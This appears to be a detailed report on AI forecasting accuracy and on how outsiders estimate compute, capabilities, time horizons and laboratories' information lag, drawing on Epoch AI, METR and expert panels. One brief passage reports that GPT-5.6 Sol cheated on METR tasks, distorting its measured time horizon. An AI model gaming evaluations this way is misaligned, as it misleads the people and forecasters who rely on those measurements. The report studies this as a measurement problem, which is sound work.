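| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
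| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On average, experts gave these outcomes about two and a half times as much probability as superforecasters did. This counts in the experts' favour, but less than it seems to, because the four outcomes are closer to one test than to four. They all depended on the rapid improvement of language models, so anyone who expected that would have done well on all of them.

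The experts' optimism about technology also made them less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology, though both groups expected too much. The median expert thought that machines would be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and the median superforecaster thought 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

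Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. The institute's sample of educated members of the public did far worse. They scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, a score that would place a participant at the 3rd percentile.

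Two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend, did at least as well as the individual forecasters. This is partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Even so, the result gives some reason to doubt that superforecasters are reliably better than simple statistics.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. It probably beat a forecast of no change, though the evidence is weak, and it did not beat extrapolating the trend. Anyone using these forecasts would therefore gain far more by taking the median than by picking the right kind of forecaster.

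### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The tournament's forecasts predate ChatGPT. The most substantial newer source is a panel that the same institute has surveyed regularly since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts as 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. It scores forecasts as questions resolve and ties some of the rewards to accuracy. Sarma and colleagues think the panel may help separate real changes of mind from noise because it surveys the same people repeatedly.

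"Superforecaster" has a fairly strict meaning here. Most of the 60 superforecasters finished in the top 2% of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency, and the rest earned the title on a public forecasting site. They also appear to work harder than the experts. In the early surveys, the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 for the median expert and 29 for the public.

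The forecasts of the panel's industry members do not differ systematically from those of its academics, economists and policy specialists. The differences between the groups are small and rarely statistically significant. If people in the industry knew something decisive that outsiders miss, their forecasts would probably reflect it.

I would not rely on this very heavily, though, because most of these people are not insiders. Only 20 of the 76 worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and Nvidia mainly makes chips. Laboratory staff were also reluctant to take part, making up 18% of the people the researchers wanted to hear from but only 8% of those who answered the first survey. Murphy and colleagues compensated by giving more weight to the staff who did respond, which hardly changed the results. But reweighting can't recover the views of those who didn't respond, and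 the staff who know the most may have the strongest reasons not to take part.

The panel has existed too briefly for a full accuracy score, but the early signs resemble those from the tournament. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, it forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the median forecast for 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the correct answer for 2026 will therefore be 33% or higher.

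The forecasting error looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader of the post commented that the score was based on only 15 problems. When the panel made its forecast, several leading models had solved one each. The median expert expected about two, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Scores on a benchmark this small can jump a long way when a model solves a few more problems, so forecasters should have given wide ranges.

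The panel's time-horizon forecasts come from a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. They use an 80% success rate, which gives a shorter horizon than the usual 50%. The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) points out that this was almost what experts and superforecasters expected for the end of the year, more than seven months later.

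Both groups' median forecasts match the older, slower trend, which suggests what went wrong, whatever reasoning the panellists used. When the survey opened, about 8.4 months of the year remained. If the horizon doubled every seven months, the average pace from 2019 to 2025, it would grow from 1.5 hours to about 3.4 hours (1.5 × 2^(8.4/7)) by the end of December, almost exactly what both groups predicted. If it doubled every four months, it would reach about 6.4 hours.

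They were even more cautious about the longer run. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. Extending even the seven-month trend from 1.5 hours would give eight hours by about September 2027. So the experts expected the trend to continue in 2026 and then slow markedly. That may be right, but it is a strong claim and needs a reason.

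Superforecasters no longer expect slower AI progress than experts do, though many people still believe this. They expected the eight-hour mark two years earlier than experts did. They were the more pessimistic group in the 2022 tournament and still expected slightly less progress in the panel's first surveys, but they have since changed their minds faster. Panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, and the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 of a level, against 0.20 for the experts. Their median date for AGI, on a very demanding definition and assuming it arrives before 2100, is now 2047, against 2050 for experts.

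Both groups may have underestimated the pace of AI progress even in their own profession. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) discusses a panel survey in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on a forecasting benchmark by 2028, and the median expert expected this by 2030. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute thought AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters on that benchmark.

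Later assessments point the same way. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and only company leaders had been too optimistic, though slightly. Todd counts his own forecasts among those that were too slow, which makes the comparison more credible. But he chose which forecasts to compare, and a period of unusually fast progress will make whoever expected the most look better at forecasting than they are.

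Specialists in AI forecasting were surprised too. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had given a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would arrive before 2029. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called the recent acceleration very unexpected in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now think such AI will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development. A year earlier, staff of the same organisation had predicted faster progress than occurred on some of the AI Digest survey's benchmarks. Because the direction of a forecaster's error may change from year to year, it would be a mistake to correct everyone's forecasts by a fixed amount.

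### Does subject knowledge make base rates obsolete?

People who expect rapid progress often argue that nobody should defer to superforecasters about AI. Superforecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before. The argument is that someone who understands the technology can see that AI is about to develop in a way that has no historical precedent, so base rates no longer apply and a good record of forecasting elections and wars is irrelevant.

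The standard reply is that this argument is circular. The two sides disagree about whether AI will break with past patterns, so one side can't dismiss the other by assuming that it will. An expert on carbon capture could have made the same argument in 2022, and the experts in the tournament were off by a factor of 60.

I think the reply is logically correct, but it does not show that superforecasters are right about AI. To test the claim, we need cases in which the two groups gave different answers in advance, and the tournament supplied some. The experts were less wrong about AI, while the superforecasters were less wrong about climate technology. A general rule that subject knowledge beats base rates would have failed on one of these two subjects, and so would a general rule in favour of superforecasters.

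The results also suggest that the forecasters chose a poor base rate. A forecaster who looked at MATH in 2021 could have noted that the best score was only 6.9% and that most humans would get less than half the problems right, and concluded that progress would be slow. Another could have asked how fast scores usually rise after researchers introduce a new benchmark. On LAMBADA, an older test of language models, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Using that rise as a base rate would have made 50% on MATH much less surprising.

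Expertise helps with this choice because experts are more likely to have heard of LAMBADA and Minerva, or to notice that the doubling time has changed. But the success of simple trend extrapolation in the tournament is evidence against the idea that the past has become useless as a guide. Experts who ignored base rates altogether would have given up a method that did at least as well as their own judgement.

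Deciding whose judgement to rely on is harder for events with no close precedent, such as AI taking over AI research. The choice between base rates may determine the whole forecast, and we have no resolved questions to show who chooses well. Someone who claims that their knowledge overrides the historical record should at least name something they expect in the next year that a generalist would not. If it happens, we have some evidence for their judgement that does not depend on already accepting their conclusion.

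### A rule for combining groups

For a question that resolves within a year or two, the evidence supports giving equal weight to a human forecast and a trend forecast. The human forecast averages the median forecasts of experts, superforecasters and, where one exists, a forecasting platform's crowd. It leaves out the general public. Taking the median within each group brings the largest gain in accuracy, and the groups get equal weight because none has shown a lasting advantage. The trend forecast averages the results of extending the trend at each pace that the data could plausibly support.

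On 20 April 2026, this method would have given a central forecast of about 4.2 hours for the time horizon at the end of the year. That figure weights people and trend equally. The experts' 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' 3.5 average about 3.45. The trend gives 3.4 hours if the horizon doubles every seven months and 6.4 if it doubles every four, which average 4.9. The range should extend well above 6.4, since several of these forecasts failed by putting too little probability on very fast progress. The equal weights are a judgement call, and someone with good evidence that the pace had changed should move towards the faster figure.

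The procedure does not help when everyone makes the same mistake. Averaging the two groups' probabilities for the AI outcomes in the tournament gives about 17%, which is better than the superforecasters' figure and worse than the experts', but still very low for things that happened. Forecasters read the same papers and one another's posts, so a hundred of them may have much less independent information than their number suggests. This is the main reason for including the trend, which does not depend on their opinions about what is plausible.

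A more serious limit is that accuracy in the short run has not shown whose views to adopt on whether AI threatens humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute analysed the tournament's data and found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk were all close to zero, with the most accurate participants not consistently more or less worried than the others. More of the questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

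Until then, track records can't settle the disagreement, which is very large. AI researchers disagree even among themselves. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 survey, their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and about a quarter of them gave 25% or more. The Forecasting Research Institute once recruited 22 people because they disagreed about the risk. The worried group, all domain experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

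The arithmetic mean of those two numbers is about 10%. The geometric mean, which people often use for quantities that differ by large factors, is about 1.5%. The choice of formula changes the answer almost sevenfold, and we can't tell from either group's record which one to use. With a gap this wide, reporting both groups' numbers and reasons is better than publishing an average that neither group believes.

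## Collecting public evidence on compute and capabilities

Most of the measurements that forecasters use to extend AI trends come from Epoch AI, which estimates computing power and combines benchmark scores into an index, and from METR, which measures time horizons. Neither organization has access to the laboratories' internal records, so their estimates depend on assumptions, which determine how far wrong the figures could be.

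### Estimating the compute behind a model

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Laboratories often withhold this number, but an outsider who knows something about the hardware can estimate it by multiplying the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip, the share of that speed the chips reach in practice (the utilisation) and the length of the training run.

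Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its database of models, works through the case of ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI wrote that the largest version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, which could mean 250 of Nvidia's V100 chips running for ten days. A V100 can perform 125 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit number format. OpenAI did not name the format, but Epoch assumes that a major company would have used 16 bits in 2020. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so Epoch also assumes 30% utilisation. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the estimate is:

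2,500 × (125 × 10^12) × 0.3 × 86,400 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

The guess about utilisation probably adds little error. Large training runs typically reach 30% to 50%, and taking the top of that range would raise the estimate to about 1.4 × 10^22. An unknown number format can add more. For MedBERT, a small medical model, it could change the estimate by a factor of four. Epoch labels each estimate by its uncertainty. The 90% interval extends a factor of 3 in each direction for a "confident" estimate, 10 for a "likely" one and 31 for a "speculative" one. Epoch's example of a speculative estimate is GPT-4, for which it had to rely on second-hand reports of the hardware and the length of the run.

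If the developer publishes the sizes of the model and its training data, Epoch prefers to count the operations directly. Each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) is used in about two operations for every token, or word fragment, that the model processes. Working backwards through the model to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

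For many closed models, outsiders lack the facts needed to calculate training compute directly, so Epoch AI infers it from benchmark scores. It fits a curve relating compute to score for models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the closed model's score. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was too high by a factor of 4.6.

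Different methods can also give different estimates for the same model. Benchmark scores implied that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was trained with 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. In an analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumed that training what appears to be the same model took between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and lasted 90 to 165 days. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit format. At 30% utilisation, even the low ends of both ranges give about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and the high ends give more than four times as much.

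### Where the compute record breaks off

Estimating training compute from benchmark scores fails for reasoning models, which use extra computing power to work through a problem before answering. A high score may come from that extra computation rather than from a larger training run. Epoch therefore gives no figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and says only that each probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train.

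In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's year-old Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Laboratories may well have completed larger runs since. The Grok 4 figure is also hard to check. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours, which gives 5.3 × 10^26 FLOP assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 30% utilisation. However, the estimates of FLOP and H100-hours both rest largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch describes as often vague, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

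Training compute has also become a worse guide to capability. OpenAI used to increase it about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 broke this pattern, which a forecaster in early 2025 could reasonably have expected to continue. New methods of post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on large amounts of text, let OpenAI get better results from a smaller model. Epoch expected GPT-6 to return to the old pattern, but outsiders can't test that unless OpenAI discloses how much compute it used.

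Epoch AI also points out that it is unclear what to count. If a laboratory uses a large model to write training data for a small one, the small model's compute arguably includes some of the large one's. Most charts also count only the final training run, so a laboratory could double its experiments without changing the figure shown. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about 10% went into the final training runs of the models it released.

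### Tracking data centres from above

Data centres are much harder to hide than training runs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers find them through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. The researchers then look for the cooling units, rows of backup generators and electrical substation that distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. Local permits often give the number of generators and their capacity. Satellite images taken months apart show when builders cleared the land and finished the roofs.

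The researchers estimate power from cooling capacity, because nearly all the electricity chips consume turns into heat. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model of cooling equipment gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched the water flow in a permit. They divide this capacity by an allowance for heat from other equipment to get the power available to the computers.

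The last step converts power into a number of chips. For example, a building with 100 megawatts for its computers could run around 69,000 H100s. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts. The rest of the server multiplies that by about 1.82, and networking and other computing equipment by a further 1.14, which makes about 1,450 watts per chip. Epoch usually has to infer which chips a building contains from what the company was buying at the time.

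Epoch thinks 80% of its estimates of computer power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. That is much better than estimates of training compute for most closed models. The researchers' first analysis of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, however, gave 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size, because they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. They now compare several sources where they can. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch settled on 147.

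On 3 December 2026 Epoch estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Small sites are easy to miss, and Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling equipment outside. Outsiders would struggle to repeat the work. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch publishes its method but not the details of how to analyse an image, while the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its competing model to companies.

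Knowing what equipment a data center contains does not show which developer uses it, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, often on secret terms. Epoch AI estimates the computing capacity of five leading developers separately, by combining the power figures they disclose with financial filings and analysts' estimates. These estimates cover research, training and serving customers together, so they do not show how much computing any one model used.

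### Combining benchmarks into one index

Any single benchmark measures only part of the range of ability. Weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones all score near the maximum. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many benchmarks into one scale. In its basic form, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a that describes how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The expected score is

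1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

and Epoch finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the published scores at once.

Suppose for simplicity that every slope is 1. Model A scores 90% on an easy benchmark and 20% on a hard one. Model B has taken only the hard one and scored 50%. The formula puts B about 1.4 units above A and predicts that B would score about 97% on the easy benchmark. This is how the index compares models that have never taken the same benchmarks, provided other models connect them.

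Epoch AI sets the scale so that GPT-5 scores 150. The differences between the top models' scores are often smaller than the uncertainty. In mid-2026, for example, Epoch scored GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7 (range 159.0 to 164.9) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, and the two ranges overlapped almost completely. In November 2026 Epoch changed to a Bayesian version of the model, partly to justify these ranges better.

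A single number can also hide differences that matter to a forecaster. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the ECI in September 2026 with 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable led by 167 to 164, so someone forecasting the automation of programming would have picked the wrong leader from the overall score. Faults in the underlying benchmarks also affect the ECI. If laboratories train for the tests, the inflated results raise the index too.

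### How METR measures a time horizon

In its original study, METR first timed skilled workers on a set of mostly software tasks, paying them extra for speed or success. An attempt failed if the person gave up, submitted a wrong answer or had not finished after eight hours. METR took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task, so if one person took two hours and another took eight, the length was four hours. Leaving out the people who failed can make a hard task look shorter than it would be for a typical worker.

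It then ran AI models on the same tasks, with no time limit and a generous allowance of tokens. For each model it fitted a curve relating the chance of success to the length of the task. We can write such a curve as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

where t is the human time, H is the time horizon and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance of success is 50%. The horizon is therefore a measure of difficulty. A 12-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for 12 hours, or that anyone could safely leave it alone for that long.

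The same curve also gives the 80% horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took these values from METR's data file, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

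The two horizons for Opus 4.6 imply that b is about 0.6. With that value, the curve gives the model a 60% chance of completing a six-hour task and a 40% chance of completing a 24-hour one. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of about 2.4, but the 80% horizon grew by a factor of only 1.4. The intervals are too wide to support a firm conclusion from this one comparison. Still, a forecaster interested in work that people could delegate without checking should prefer the 80% figure, and would have seen much slower progress over those three months.

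Horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) changed its tasks and testing software in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models themselves had not changed. The revision also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. A separate calculation from WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, gave horizons almost four times as long as METR's but a similar doubling time of about five months. The growth rate therefore seems to depend less on the choice of tasks than the horizon lengths do, though changing the tasks can affect it too.

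### Models that exceed the test

The suite that METR adopted in January has 228 tasks, and only five of them take a skilled person 16 hours or longer. Nobody can time a 16-hour task under an eight-hour limit, so the lengths of these five presumably also depend on estimates. Once a model succeeds at most of the shorter tasks, the task length at which it succeeds half the time falls in a range with almost no data, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Estimates become imprecise even before they reach 16 hours, as with Opus 4.6, whose interval runs from 5 hours to 60.

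Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. The estimate is lower if those attempts count as failures than if they count as successes. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or four and a half doublings. If horizons double every four months, a forecaster's choice between those two figures moves every projected date by about a year and a half.

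METR's public record has also fallen behind the models. When Metavert read the data on 6 October 2026, the last logged update was from 8 May, months before the release of GPT-6 Astra. Other researchers have measured a different kind of time horizon for Astra, on tasks that a model has to answer without writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates the 50% horizon at between 8 minutes and an hour. The range is wide because Astra scored close to the maximum on those tasks too. The same researchers' earlier median forecast, from data up to April 2026, was that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028.

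Fixed benchmarks have the same problem. Sarma and colleagues report that leading ones often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. Benchmark developers respond with harder versions, which can confuse anyone tracking scores over time. For example, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which matches the best score on the original OSWorld at the end of 2025, so a reader who missed the "2.0" would conclude that nothing had improved.

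### Depending on the companies under test

The laboratory decides which evaluators get early access to a model and for how long, and the version they test may differ from the one it sells. For example, METR's figure for Claude Mythos came from an early version. After release, outsiders can run their own tests on whatever the laboratory has made available. This is slower but gives the laboratory less control.

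Laboratories also pay for some of the tests. Epoch developed FrontierMath with funding from OpenAI, but did not disclose the funding until December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3's record score on the test. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and Epoch had not told all the mathematicians who wrote them about the arrangement. Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material, and later acknowledged that it should have been more open.

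No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke the agreement. OpenAI's own score for o3 was higher than Epoch's, but more computing time or a different selection of problems could explain the difference. Readers had to take the company's word that it had kept the agreement, and at first they did not know about its funding or access. Epoch now discloses both. It also withholds the solutions to some problems from OpenAI. A model trained on the solutions OpenAI can see should do noticeably worse on the problems whose solutions are withheld.

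This check is useful, but it is weak when the held-out set is small. On 50 problems, a model that solves half on average will often score 7 points higher or lower by chance. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder for outsiders to find. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a repost of Epoch's 2026 announcements, describes a large correction, and a forecaster should not join scores from before and after it into one trend.

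A leaderboard that anyone can inspect has different weaknesses, one of which is that the ranked model may not be the one released. On LMArena, people vote for the better of two anonymous answers to their question. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick entered in second place, and Meta advertised the result. The entry was an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, so the votes, though real, were little evidence about the model that people could download. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a different version. LMArena also changed its rules and added the released model, which came 32nd.

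Requiring the tested model to be the one on sale would have helped prevent this. Held-out problems would not have, since the voters constantly supplied new questions. To address contamination, where test questions leak into a model's training data, Sarma and colleagues recommend benchmarks that add new questions every month or generate them during the test, along with private test sets maintained by organisations outside the laboratories.

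### Which measures to use for which forecast

Data-centre records are the best public evidence for forecasting computing power one to three years ahead, because data centres take that long to build and the public can see the construction. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and its computing capacity has doubled every seven months. Projects are sometimes delayed, so a building that already has a roof is stronger evidence of future capacity than a permit.

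Financial records have become a useful complement to other public evidence for companies that publish them. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in 2023. That supports a forecast of the company's total resources, but not of the size of its next training run. For closed models from 2026, I would treat any figure for training run size as a guess about the order of magnitude.

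METR's horizons remain good evidence of how fast models improved up to early 2026, as long as every point comes from the same version of the suite. They are poor evidence of which current model leads, and the ECI is better for that if the gap between models is larger than the uncertainty. A benchmark score is most trustworthy when an outside organisation tested the released model on problems the laboratory had not seen. A laboratory's own score is still worth recording, with a note of who measured it.

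None of these capability measures translates directly into useful work. Epoch AI warns that the machine-learning problems in RE-Bench are tidy, with quick feedback and few things happening at once, unlike real research on a large codebase. In November 2026, Epoch gave six models real tasks from its staff's work. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-ranked models on its index, but none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

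## Estimating what the laboratories have not published

The figures from Epoch AI and METR cover only models that a laboratory has released or shown to someone outside. Epoch AI's table of models, for example, lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as "Unreleased", with no score. To judge how capable the best models are today, a forecaster also has to estimate the information lag, the delay between insiders learning something and outsiders learning it.

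### The crystal-ball estimate

The most direct estimate comes from Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. In 2026, he estimated that the private information he would get by taking a job at a frontier laboratory would be as useful to him as learning immediately everything he would know in 2.5 months. The laboratory staff he asked gave a similar median answer. He calls this a guess, is not very sure of it, and would like someone to run a proper survey.

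The guess depends on Buck's contacts at the laboratories. For someone who relies on the news, n would probably be larger, because they would learn more from the job and less from the crystal ball, which shows only what they would have heard anyway.

Buck's guess is also about how useful the information is for making AI go well, rather than for forecasting accurately. He gives most weight to safety work, such as how laboratories train a model's character and how managers react to evidence that a model is misbehaving. He ranks early knowledge of capabilities second, and algorithms and model designs last. Someone forecasting next year's benchmark scores would care much more about the last two, so their n could be higher or lower than his.

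The job and the crystal ball also help with different questions. A crystal ball showing the next 2.5 months would let a forecaster answer almost any public question about any company that resolves in that time. A job at Anthropic would be far better for learning what Anthropic plans to train next year, but of little use for predicting OpenAI's revenue.

### Objections to the estimate

Several readers replied that Buck's essay left out important effects. One argued that employees learn by running their own experiments, and that reading all of a laboratory's internal documents would teach an outsider much less. Buck had deliberately counted only information, so this is partly an objection to the question he asked. But knowing from experience which ideas work would help a forecaster, and his 2.5-month estimate leaves that out.

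Another reader pointed out that working at a laboratory can make some things harder to understand. Employees who believe they and their colleagues know the secret to achieving some capability may disregard outside research on it, much as established companies have often known about a new competitor but thought it irrelevant. This would make the job worth less than Buck estimates.

A third objection is that people inside a laboratory may work on an idea for years before anyone knows whether it will succeed. Many such ideas fail, but the reader who raised this objection considered them a much better signal than Twitter posts. If so, 2.5 months may be about right for news of the next model but much too short for research directions, which matter more to a forecast for 2030.

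### What laboratories kept secret, and for how long

The lag has varied a lot. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, about seven months before its release on 14 March 2023. ChatGPT came out in between, so people outside were getting used to a weaker model while OpenAI was already testing a stronger one. OpenAI kept improving GPT-4 during those months, so insiders did not have the finished product in August, but they could already see that it was much more capable than its predecessors.

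The release of GPT-4 showed the public what the model could do, but OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omitted its size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Public knowledge of a model's capabilities can therefore lag the laboratory's by seven months, while public knowledge of its methods lags by much longer.

The important secret about o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, was the method itself. OpenAI trained it to reason step by step before answering, using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Buck counts ten months of secrecy, from November 2023, when the Q* project already existed, to o1's release in September 2024. The project may be older, and its early results may have been much weaker than o1. Buck has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors knew about the method, which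 suggests that even insiders can misjudge how secret their work is.

In 2022 DeepMind published its Chinchilla scaling results, which show how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training data. The best ratio was about 20 tokens for each parameter. Since training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens operations, a budget of 6 × 10^23 FLOP is best spent on a model with about 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. A laboratory that had been building larger models on less text could get a better model for the same money. According to Buck, people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew this before DeepMind published it. He does not say how long before, but he thinks the results would have helped outsiders predict AI progress.

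Information that laboratories keep secret can also be a reason to expect slower progress. Buck believes OpenAI's staff knew long before outsiders that scaling up reinforcement learning on long, multi-step tasks would not by itself produce massive gains. Laboratories have little reason to announce a disappointing result, and some outsiders built scenarios of rapid progress partly on the assumption that this method would work.

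The best-documented recent case is Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company made an early version available for internal use on 24 February 2026. It published the card, with the evaluation results, 42 days later, on 7 April, although Buck describes this lag as one month. METR added a time horizon for an early version of the model to its public data on 8 May, 73 days after internal use began. Most people could not use a comparable model until June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity.

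Outsiders got Mythos's scores fairly quickly, but they did not learn why the scores were so high. Anthropic found that the model's gains exceeded the previous trend. According to *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, the company attributed the gains it could identify to human research but said the details were too sensitive to publish. A forecaster needs those details to judge whether Mythos was a one-time jump or the start of a faster trend.

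Working inside a laboratory did not always improve forecasts. Insiders failed to foresee ChatGPT's popularity and the quality of DeepSeek V3. During Mythos's first weeks of internal use, some Anthropic employees claimed that it had made major research contributions on its own, but the claims did not hold up when the company investigated them. An outsider who heard these claims from a friend at Anthropic could easily have made a worse forecast as a result.

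### Open-weight models as a rough check

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. The time developers take to match a closed model with an open-weight one gives a rough idea of how long the closed laboratory's technical secrets kept competitors behind.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months for January to May 2026. The Chinese model Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 153.5, so Kimi was at least five months behind. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used another index and found that GLM-5.2, the latest open-weight model in the comparison, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier.

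The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch found open-weight models about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, and six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Britain's AI Security Institute had earlier estimated the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

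These figures start from the closed model's release, so they leave out the time it spent inside the laboratory. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* used the WeirdML machine-learning benchmark and found that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4. Adding the seven months before GPT-4's release gives more than 19 months. The first really capable open-weight reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, appeared four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1, though it did not fully catch up. OpenAI had kept its work on reasoning secret for ten months before the preview, so it stayed ahead of open-weight developers for at least 14 months.

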